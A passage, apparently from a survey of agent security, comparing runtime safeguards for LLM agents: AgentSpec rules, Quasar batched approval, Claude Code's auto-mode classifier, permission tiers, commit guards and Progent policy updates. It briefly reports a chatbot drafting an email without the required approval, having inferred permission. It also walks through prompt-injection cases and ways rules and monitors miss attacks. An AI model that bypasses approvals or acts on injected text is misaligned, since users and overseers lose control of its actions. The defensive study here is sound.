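According to the paper's abstract, AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions "in over 90% of code agent cases", but these totals give 333 of 422, or 79%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent was supposed to write code with a missing default case or a duplicate key. None of the 58 programs it ran in those categories broke a rule, because the agent had left the faults out, as Wang and colleagues found. Without those two categories, the result is 333 of 364, or 91.5%.

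However, that figure still counts the 58 programs that the researchers flagged and then released. (Both numbers are 58 by coincidence.) If we count those as safe too, and all 31 programs that escaped the rules as unsafe, then AgentSpec caught 275 of 306 unsafe programs, or just under 90%. The headline figure is therefore about right for harmful code, but not for everything the agent tried to run. The version that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, has the same headline figures in its abstract.

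Of the 31 programs that escaped the rules, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rule caught only 3 of 25. The false alarms came from four categories, including listing sensitive files and monitoring the system. In each of these, the researchers released every program the rule had flagged, so the four rules only added work for the user inspecting the programs.

The agent's own refusals also affected the mix of cases. It ran no code when told to delete sensitive files, but it ran a program for all 30 instructions about predictable cryptography. *RedCode* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also reports that agents reject risky operations on the operating system and file system more often than other kinds. As a result, about 40% of the flagged programs came from five categories, including biased code, buggy regular expressions and badly seeded random numbers.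 These are faults in a program's logic, which are very difficult to recognise in general, so the rules probably match the particular faults in the benchmark.

The bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks. They say they guarded against overfitting by developing rules on a tenth of the risky cases and testing on the rest. But the results for hand-written code rules cover all 30 cases in each category, so those results can't come from such a split. The test shows that a developer who knows what the danger looks like can usually describe it in AgentSpec, but it gives little idea of how the rules would do against a danger nobody had described.

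The code predicates also inspect the program's text without tracking how data moves through it. For example, one rule meant to catch programs that print content from untrusted websites checks for a request to a site outside an approved list and for any output. A program that fetches an untrusted page but prints only the word "done" still satisfies both predicates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking data flow would make the rule more accurate, but consider the simple version good enough as a first safeguard.

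Text matching can also miss operations that a rule is meant to catch. Ma and colleagues describe a deletion rule that recognises some of Python's ways to delete files but not `shutil.rmtree`, which removes a whole folder. Adding that name to the rule is easy, but Python has many ways to write the same operation, and an attacker can keep looking for one that the rule misses.

### Results on robots and cars

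The robot tests used SafeAgentBench, in which a simulated household robot receives dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 rules to cover 250 risky cases. One rule, which covers 96 of the cases, stops the robot just before it pours unless the target is on a list of things that may safely get wet, such as houseplants.

Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth, liquid damage. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

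The pouring rule is stronger than most of the code rules because it lists what is allowed. If the developer leaves an object off the list, the robot refuses to pour water on it, so the omission might leave a plant unwatered but won't damage a laptop. The same approach works for recipients of bank transfers, but it is much harder to apply to code because nobody can list all the harmless programs.

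Wang and colleagues tested driving rules on the Apollo system, using eight scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law, hit something or got stuck. With six rules in place, the car passed all eight. A typical rule uses the `state_change` trigger, checks for a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead and, if there is one, applies five fixed actions in order, including setting a following distance of 10 metres and an overtaking distance of 20 metres.

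The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the rules and the scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier project by some of the same researchers on repairing this kind of driving error. The result shows that AgentSpec can express those repairs and apply them while the car is moving. It provides little evidence about agents that use language models, since Apollo doesn't contain one.

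### Hand-written rules on new cases

Ma and colleagues provide a harder test of hand-written AgentSpec rules. They took the existing expert rules for code and for household robots and ran them on newly labelled traces, half or so of them safe. For comparison, they also gave a language model ten labelled examples and had it judge the same traces. Their precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

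| Agent | Method | Unsafe traces caught | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | AgentSpec rules | 37 of 38 | 31 |
| Code | Model as judge | 26 of 38 | 0 |
| Robot | AgentSpec rules | 17 of 52 | 0 |
| Robot | Model as judge | 48 of 52 | 9 |

The code rules caught nearly everything unsafe, but almost half of their alarms were false. The robot rules raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the unsafe traces, far short of the perfect result in the original tests.

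Some of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Ma and colleagues, who were building a tool to repair rules like these, deliberately included safe programs that resemble the dangerous ones. They also counted a robot trace as unsafe if, for example, the robot carried liquid near electronics, even when nothing got wet. But a developer's definition of unsafe will rarely match a benchmark's exactly, so the original results are probably closer to a best case than to what a new user of AgentSpec should expect.

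The model judge did much better than the rules did on robots, but it let through almost a third of the unsafe programs. For code, a developer who can tolerate false alarms would probably prefer the rules.

Some harms involve no single action that a rule would forbid. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that split a harmful task into a series of requests, each permissible on its own. It reports that enforcing rules on individual actions fails against these attacks. All three of AgentSpec's creators worked on the paper. An AgentSpec predicate can look back at earlier steps, so a rule could catch such an attack if the developer anticipated the combination of steps.

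### Leaving the decision to the model or the user

Stopping and set actions are fully fixed fallbacks because the developer decides what will happen before the agent starts. With self-examination, AgentSpec detects the violation reliably but leaves the remedy to the model that caused it. If a prompt injection led the model to propose a bad transfer, the injected text is normally still in its context when it reconsiders. The model might then propose a smaller transfer to the same attacker, which would go through if it broke no rule.

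The AgentSpec experiments offer little evidence on how well self-examination works, because the paper's printed hand-written rules all use one of the other responses. The nearest evidence comes from the ProbGuard tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, where warning the model left more unsafe runs than stopping it did. Letting the model try again is probably fine after a missed identity check, but `stop` or `user_inspection` is a better choice for a payment to a stranger.

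User inspection keeps the model out of the decision, but it requires a user who can tell a harmful action from a harmless one. In the code tests, the users were the researchers who had written the rules, and they analysed what each flagged program would do before deciding whether to allow it. Most people would not read a Python program that carefully, and about one in six of these prompts concerned a program that turned out to be harmless. Dana can judge a payment to a roofer more easily. But AgentSpec prompts the user for each action, so if she had ten new bills to pay, she would get ten prompts and might approve the last few without looking.

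## How can tool calls wait until the user has approved them?

Dana would find it easier to review all ten payments on one screen than to answer AgentSpec's ten separate prompts. But an agent that chooses one tool call at a time usually hasn't chosen the tenth payment when it proposes the first, so there is no complete list to show her.

An agent that writes a program decides more of its tool calls in advance. Many agents now respond to a request with a code action, a short Python program that calls tools using loops and conditions. *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language for running these programs. Quasar runs as much of the program as it can without permission, then asks the user to approve every call that is ready to run.

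Kamath and colleagues classify this as lazy evaluation, a slightly confusing name because in most programming languages "lazy" means that the computer doesn't work out a value until something needs it. Quasar normally runs code as early as it can and delays only the question to the user.

### Internal code and external calls

Suppose the bank adds two tools. `find_bills` lists a month's unpaid bills, and `pay_bill` pays one bill and returns "ok" or "failed". Dana asks the assistant to pay her October bills and tell her whether every payment went through. The agent might write this program:

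```
bills = find_bills("October")
all_paid = True
for bill in bills:
    if pay_bill(bill) == "failed":
        all_paid = False
return all_paid
```

The two tool calls are external calls, which read or affect something outside the program. Everything else is internal code, including the loop, the comparison with "failed" and the changes to `all_paid`. Internal code can't send money or leak data by itself, so Quasar can run it without asking for approval.

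Python runs the statements in order without making this distinction, so if the first payment needs approval, the whole program stops there. Dana learns about the second payment only after she has approved or rejected the first.

### Running a program by rewriting it

Quasar runs a program by repeatedly applying rewrite rules that replace it with a simpler program, until only the answer is left. For example, one rule replaces an `if` statement with its first branch when the condition is `True`. Another replaces a loop over a known list with one copy of the loop's body for each item. These internal rules have no effect outside the program. A separate external rule replaces a finished tool call with its result.

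If Dana has two bills, the program runs like this:

1. The call `find_bills("October")` is ready to run, because its only argument is a plain value. The loop has to wait for its result.
2. The call returns a list containing "roofer" and "plumber". Quasar puts the list into the program and unrolls the loop:

```
all_paid = True
if pay_bill("roofer") == "failed":
    all_paid = False
if pay_bill("plumber") == "failed":
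    all_paid = False
return all_paid
```

3. Both payments now have plain values as arguments, so both are ready. The second does not have to wait for the first.
4. Both return "ok". Quasar reduces each comparison to `False`, removes the two `if` statements, and is left with `return True`.

A call inside a branch, however, has to wait until the branch's condition is known. If Dana had said to pay the plumber only if the roofer's payment went through, the plumber's payment would be inside an `if`, and Quasar would not process it until the roofer's payment had finished. Dana would therefore never get an approval request for a payment that the program might not make.

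In step 4, Quasar could have simplified either `if` statement first and got the same answer. Mell and colleagues designed the rules so that the order never affects the answer, a property called confluence. Similarly, you can calculate (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) by starting with either bracket. Confluence lets Quasar put off the calls that need approval and continue with other parts of the program.

The property relies on each variable having only one value. In the Python program, `all_paid` starts as `True` and may later become `False`, so the result of reading it depends on when you read it. Quasar's translator gets rid of this by creating a new variable for each update:

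```
all_paid_0 = True
status     = pay_bill("roofer")
all_paid_1 = False if status == "failed" else all_paid_0
```

In a loop, it passes the latest value from each item to the next.

Confluence covers the program's own logic, but tools can affect one another through the outside world. Suppose a program reads Dana's balance and pays a bill, and neither call uses the other's result. Both calls are ready to run at the same time, so the balance might be read before or after the payment. Somebody has to declare that one call depends on the other, and Mell and colleagues allow for labels on external calls that do this.

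### Writing Quasar in Python

Language models are trained on a great deal of Python and no Quasar, and Mell and colleagues found that the models write Quasar poorly. So the model writes Python, and a translator converts it to Quasar. The translator supports function calls, assignments to local variables, `if` statements and `for` loops. It does not support classes and some other Python features, but a program that just calls a few tools rarely needs them.

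Stating these limits in the system prompt is usually enough. If the model still writes a program that breaks them, the translator can return an error and let the model try again. This happens before the program runs, so a rejected program has had no effect, whereas a Python program that crashes halfway through may already have paid the roofer.

The restriction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Mell and colleagues had GPT-5 write programs for AgentDojo and for GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. With instructions alone, the programs translated into Quasar got 71.4% of GQA tasks right, against 71.8% for ordinary Python, and 63.4% of AgentDojo tasks, against 64.5%. Feeding the translator's errors back to the model raised Quasar's scores to 72.3% and 67.7%, although plain Python was given no second attempts. Quasar's design also lets it run independent calls in parallel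 and track the uncertainty in other models' answers.

### One question per round

With batched approval switched on, Quasar works in rounds:

1. It runs all the internal code it can, using the results of any finished calls.
2. It collects every external call whose arguments are all plain values.
3. It shows the user the whole collection and asks once.
4. If the user refuses, the program ends.
5. If the user agrees, Quasar runs the calls, waits for them to finish and goes back to step 1.

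The program returns its answer when there are no calls left to make.

For Dana's bills, the first question covers only `find_bills`, and the second covers every payment. If there are k bills, the user answers 1 + k questions with sequential Python and 2 with Quasar. For a hundred bills, that is 101 questions against 2. But if each call needs the result of the one before, every round contains a single call, and the user answers as many questions with Quasar as with sequential Python.

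The refusal rule is crude. If Dana recognises only nine of her ten payees, she still has to approve or refuse all ten payments together. Refusing also doesn't undo anything she approved in an earlier round. A better interface might let her refuse a single payment, but Quasar would then need a value to replace the missing result, and the rest of the program would have to handle that value.

Mell and colleagues report in their August 2026 version that batching cut the number of questions by an average of 26% on both GQA and AgentDojo. Only 50% of the GQA tasks and 57% of the AgentDojo tasks had any calls that could share a question, and on those tasks the cuts were 53% and 44%. On 80 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, in which the agent uses about 100 documents to research an answer, the cut was 97%. In the bill example, batching removes (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the questions, so a program like that would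 need about 66 payments to reach a 97% cut.

These figures assume that every external call needs approval. On GQA, the external calls mostly use other models to identify what is in a photograph, and on BrowseComp-Plus, they largely use a small model to read documents. Few users would want to approve these calls, so the 97% reduction comes mostly from removing approval requests that a sensible system wouldn't make. The AgentDojo figure is probably a better guide for the bank, since AgentDojo's tasks involve sending emails and paying bills.

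### Do people read what they approve?

Mell and colleagues counted questions but did not test how people answer them. If Dana sees ten payments together, she may notice one that differs from the rest, or she may glance at the first two and click "approve". Most of the evidence on how people respond to approval prompts comes from programmers who use coding agents.

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

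Most of the commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions, and this difference is better evidence about whether they read what they approve.

Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

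Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may well take more care with their own files. Still, the 13.6% figure would have to be much higher for the prompts to give good protection.

People also seem to overestimate how carefully they read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a fast assistant.

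Even a careful user can approve something harmful if the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

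Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

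The last kind of prompt, which adds a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", did best, but with only 20 people per group, its advantage over the full log could be chance. The improvement from the first row to the third is much larger. A Quasar prompt that only lists the calls and their arguments would be closest to the second row, where people still approved more than 40% of unsafe requests.

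The volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably because the volunteers' whole job was to review requests, and half the requests were unsafe. Dana would probably catch fewer, because she might see only one bad payment in a year and would be thinking about her roof at the time.

### Letting a model answer the prompt

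Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a model called a classifier decides whether to block actions, in place of the user. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. Most others go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and a prompt injection in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

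The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same action more carefully. Anthropic's March post gives the error rates:

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
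| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is rough, since it represents about nine actions out of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

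In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

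Other evidence for auto mode is less clear. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode.

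Like any model judge, auto mode's classifier gives no guarantee. Users may also find it hard to tell who made a decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers they could barely inspect or control. In one case, a tool in the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request.

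### Asking only where it matters

Formal rules can also reduce fatigue by settling the clear cases, so that the user decides only the doubtful ones. Doshi and colleagues propose sorting actions into four tiers. Their examples come from the calendar agent, but the payments assistant could use the same scheme.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private details in an email to someone not entitled to them | Account data in an email to an unapproved address |
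| Mustlist: always require | An email to every attendee after a meeting moves | A receipt after every transfer |
| Allowlist: never ask | The first such email to each attendee | A transfer to an approved recipient within the daily limit |
| Confirmation: ask the user | Including private information in an email | A transfer to a new recipient |

With these tiers, Dana would get a prompt about the new roofer but not about her regular plumber. A developer can change which calls fall in each tier, for instance by requiring confirmation for emails to outsiders but not to colleagues.

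The sorting depends on labels, such as whether data is private and whether a tool sends things outside the company. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply these labels. Providers can also answer "unsure", which triggers a confirmation. If they label most of their data "unsure", the user will again have to approve nearly every call.

Doshi and colleagues tested the scheme only in Alloy, a language for building and checking formal models. Alloy's analyser tries every possible trace up to a set length. It quickly found traces that leaked private data when the policies were absent, but none when they were in place. Safe traces, such as rescheduling a meeting and emailing the attendees, were still possible under the policies. This shows that the rules are consistent and can in principle prevent leaks while allowing safe tasks, but the test involved no real agent or user.

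*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a working program with three of the tiers: allow, deny and ask. It made the expected decision on 13 of 14 test calls. In the other, it should have asked the user about a command to delete the folder `/tmp/test`, but it denied the command because its rule against deleting the root folder, `/`, matched any path that began with a slash. The mistake was harmless here, but it shows how easily a rule can put an action in the wrong tier.

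*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes Prudentia, an agent whose data is labelled by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Prudentia asks for approval only when it cannot tell from the labels that a call complies with the policy. The researchers count the calls that need approval in successfully completed tasks, which they call the human-in-the-loop load. On AgentDojo, a basic version of this label tracking cut the load by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia, which is also told the policy so that it can take it into account when planning, cut the load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with the earlier FIDES system.

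With Prudentia, the agent can also ask the user to endorse data as trustworthy instead of approving each call. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, and each needs a consequential tool call. Because the email is untrusted, all ten calls would need approval once the agent reads it. If the user endorses the email, the agent can make all ten calls without asking again. This saves more effort than Quasar's batch, because the user doesn't have to look at the calls at all. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user endorses the email without noticing, the agent can carry out that task too.

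Like Mell and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues counted prompts without testing people, and they assumed that the user would approve the calls in successful tasks. The one experiment that bears on whether people would pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, and another had a model review the actions. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

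The standing rules cut the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

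Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show why people with fewer prompts did worse. But it suggests that ordinary users are poor at sorting tool calls into "allow", "ask" and "never" in advance. Doshi and colleagues leave the sorting to the developer of an agent with a narrow purpose, which is probably wiser. A bank, for example, knows that a transfer to a new recipient is risky and can write the rule once for all its customers.

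### When the facts change after approval

An approval can also go out of date. Suppose that at 9 a.m. the assistant asks Dana to approve a $300 payment to the plumber. She approves it at noon, but by then she has sent him $250 from her phone. The $300 was within the $500 daily limit when the assistant asked, but now it would bring the day's total to $550.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of 66 agent tasks to study it. They tried rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of the outside world, and merging the checking tool and the acting tool into one. Together, these defenses reduced the share of executed traces with such a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

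Quasar deals with part of the problem by fixing a payment's recipient and amount before Dana sees it, so the agent can't change them after she approves. But Quasar then runs the call without checking whether anything else has changed. Batching can also make the wait longer, since the user has more to read. And two payments in one batch could together exceed the daily limit, just as two sessions running at once could under AgentSpec.

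The remedy is to check again at the moment the change takes effect, with what Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, call a commit guard. For the daily limit, the bank could put the check into the database command that records the payment:

```
UPDATE daily_totals
SET    sent = sent + 300
WHERE  payee = 'Northside Plumbing'
AND    sent + 300 <= 500
```

The database tests the last line and adds the $300 in a single step, so nothing can change in between. If Dana has already sent $250, the test fails, the total stays the same and the bank holds the payment. If a batch contains two payments of $300 to the plumber, the first succeeds and the second fails.

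The commit guard could also check less specific things. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of check, using sixteen operations such as deleting files and granting access rights. In one example, an agent reads that a dataset passed validation and wants to put it into use. Before the agent acts, someone may add a harmless audit note to the record, or the data may fail a new validation. Either event changes the record's version number.

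| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Anything in the database has changed | 100% |
| Version | This record has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe action in scripted tests on a real database, as long as the conditions covered the danger. The predicate guard was much less disruptive, and its median time was 0.19 milliseconds. Checking first and writing in a separate step was unsafe in 45.5% of cases when the researchers forced a change into the gap between the check and the write. With more natural timing, it was unsafe in at most 0.2% of cases, but the gap in those tests lasted a fraction of a second, while Dana's lasted three hours.

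The predicate guard checks only the conditions it is given. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five dangers that its conditions did not mention, and it missed all five. In one, an agent granted someone a role after the approval had expired, because the condition checked whether the request had been approved but not whether the approval was still valid. The version guard caught this case because the expiry changed the record, but it missed two of the five, in which the relevant change was in a different table.

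The guard also has to use the version number that the runtime recorded. It allowed no unsafe actions when it did so, but allowed them in 4.9% of cases when it used the number in the model's proposal, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

For Dana's payments, the bank could use a predicate guard that checks the daily limit, the recipient's status and the age of her approval. A version guard would better protect against conditions the bank forgot to include, but each unnecessary block might give Dana another prompt to click through. Either guard works only if the check and the payment happen in the same step. When Zheng and colleagues put the authorisation check in a separate system, 9.1% of the scripted actions were unsafe because someone had withdrawn permission between the check and the write.

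## How do permission policies limit tool calls, and can they safely change during a task?

Dana wouldn't have to approve or refuse a transfer if the assistant had no way to make one. When she asks only for her balance, the assistant needs `verify_user` and `read_account`, but not `transfer` or `send_email`. Under the principle of least privilege in security engineering, a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. An attacker who hijacked the assistant during a balance check then couldn't use it to transfer money or send email.

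Permissions are hard to set in advance because an agent's job changes with every request, and sometimes partway through one. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives each task its own list of permitted tool calls, which a language model writes and then revises as the agent learns more. This could be unsafe because the model may be reading an attacker's text when it revises the permissions.

### Allow and forbid rules

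A Progent policy is a list of rules, each about one tool. A rule has an effect (allow or forbid), some conditions on the call's arguments, and a fallback. The conditions can compare an argument with a constant, check it against a list or a regular expression, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". For the request "Pay Northside Plumbing $300", the policy might include this rule, shown without its fallback:

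```
allow transfer when { to == "Northside Plumbing" and amount == 300 }
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent picks out the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. If one matches, Progent runs that rule's fallback in place of the call. If no forbid rule matches but an allow rule does, the call goes ahead unchanged. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

AgentSpec's rules describe violations, so forgetting a rule may let a bad transfer through, whereas forgetting one in Progent probably only stops the agent from finishing the task.

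The fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

The bank will also want some rules that hold for every task, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. People write them by hand, and they stay fixed while the agent works. Progent checks them before the task's own policy. If a generic rule matches a call, Progent applies that rule; otherwise it applies the task policy. A company, a developer and a user can each add a layer of rules, with priority in that order.

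Under this arrangement, no task policy can allow a call that a generic rule forbids. Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the combined policies allow only calls that the generic policy allows. This doesn't quite hold, because under their own definitions a call that no generic rule matches passes to the task policy, which may allow it. If the bank writes a generic rule allowing all transfers, no task policy can restrict them, so it should use generic rules to forbid risky transfers and let the task policy decide which others to allow.

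### Approved recipients and the daily limit

The bank's Rule 2, which requires approval for transfers to anyone not on the approved list, fits in one generic rule:

```
forbid transfer when { not (to in ["Northside Plumbing", "City Water"]) },
    fallback request user inspection
```

If the assistant proposes a payment to Harbor Roofing, the rule matches and Progent asks Dana. A payment to the plumber doesn't match the rule, so the task policy determines whether this task calls for it.

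A Progent condition can use only constants and the call's own arguments, so the list of approved recipients has to be written into the rule. When the bank approves a new recipient, somebody has to edit the policy, whereas an AgentSpec predicate could look up the current list. But this limitation keeps Progent's conditions simple enough for a program to work out whether one policy allows more than another, which would be infeasible for arbitrary Python code.

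Rule 3, the $500 daily limit, does not fit because it depends on how much Dana has already sent, which isn't among the call's arguments.

Updating the policy during the task could partly make up for this. After a $300 payment to the plumber, an update could lower his limit to $200. But a language model would then have to track the spending, and Progent's updater is supposed to skip calls that return no useful information, such as sending an email. It might well skip a transfer for the same reason. Dana's next request would also start with a fresh policy that didn't reflect the earlier payment.

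### How a model writes and updates the policy

Writing a policy by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a model generate one before the agent starts. The model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then lists the tools the task needs, with limits on their arguments. Shi and colleagues assume the user is honest, so the model's input at this stage contains nothing from an attacker.

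A user's request often doesn't settle what the agent will need. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools that read email, look up Slack details and post messages. When the agent learns that the user's Slack handle is `alice`, the model proposes limiting posts to that handle. One of the recent emails the agent then reads contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to `eve@evil.com`.

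The to-do list and the attacker's instruction both reach the model as text that a tool returned, and both seem to call for new permissions. If the model never acted on such text, the agent couldn't do what the user asked. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of Progent, since hostile tool results may lead its policy updater to relax the policy.

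Progent's first defence is to split each update into two requests to the model. The first is to check whether the latest tool call could justify an update, and it leaves out the tool's result. If the answer is yes, Progent sends a second request for a new policy, this time with the result included. This keeps injected text away from the updater when a call's result shouldn't be relevant to the policy. It seems less useful for email, because the contents of an email often are relevant.

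### Checking whether an update widens the policy

The second defence does not depend on a model. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval.

It can't compare the two sets by listing them, since an email body can be almost any text. It uses an SMT solver instead, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. For a given tool, let Φ_P(v) mean that P allows a call with arguments v, so that no forbid rule matches v and at least one allow rule does. The update is a narrowing if, for every tool and every v,

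Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

In effect, the solver searches for a counterexample, a call that the new policy would allow but the current one would not. Suppose the current policy allows transfers of up to $500 to Northside Plumbing.

| Proposed rule | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northside Plumbing, up to $200 | None | Narrowing |
| Northside Plumbing, up to $600 | $550 to Northside Plumbing | Expansion |
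| Northside Plumbing or Harbor Roofing, up to $200 | $50 to Harbor Roofing | Expansion |

The last update lowers the limit but still needs approval, because it adds a recipient.

The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In the Slack example, the injected email may lead the model to propose `send_email`, but the solver will still classify the update as an expansion.

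The guarantee's protection depends on how strict the starting policy is. In the Slack example, the agent may post to anyone between the second and third policies. If an attacker altered the Slack lookup to return the handle `eve`, the model would propose limiting posts to `eve`, the solver would correctly report a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking. The agent would then send the summary of the user's inbox to the attacker. This would not violate monotonic confinement, because the earlier policy already allowed that message.

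Updates that expand a policy are safe only if whoever approves them judges them correctly. The developer can have Progent refuse all expansions, approve them all, approve them for certain tools, or ask a person. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every call. But a successful injection would appear as one of those prompts, and the person might approve it. A request to add one email address to a policy doesn't look especially alarming, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command they were shown.

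Some attacks need no new permissions. An attacker might cause an AI travel agent to book one legitimate hotel over another, or to give the user false information in its final answer. Shi and colleagues exclude both kinds of attack from Progent's scope.

### Results with model-written and hand-written policies

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

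| Policy on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Model-written, never updated | 2.5% |
| Model-written, all expansions approved | 1.0% |
| Model-written, all expansions refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Model-written, a person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

The 1.0% is the headline result, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. But Progent approved every expansion in that setting, so the solver's answer did not affect what the agent could do. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o writes good policies, but almost no evidence about the value of monotonic confinement. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, before any update.

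The researchers wrote part of the "model-written" policies themselves, namely generic rules that allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. The person in the last row is an idealised one who never gives unrestricted access to a tool such as `send_money` and always rejects a malicious address. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel.

The second benchmark was Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. Here the model wrote the policies with no generic rules, and the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules brought the rate to 0%, which is unsurprising because the people who wrote them used knowledge that the model didn't have, and a rule can easily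 block a tool already known to be malicious.

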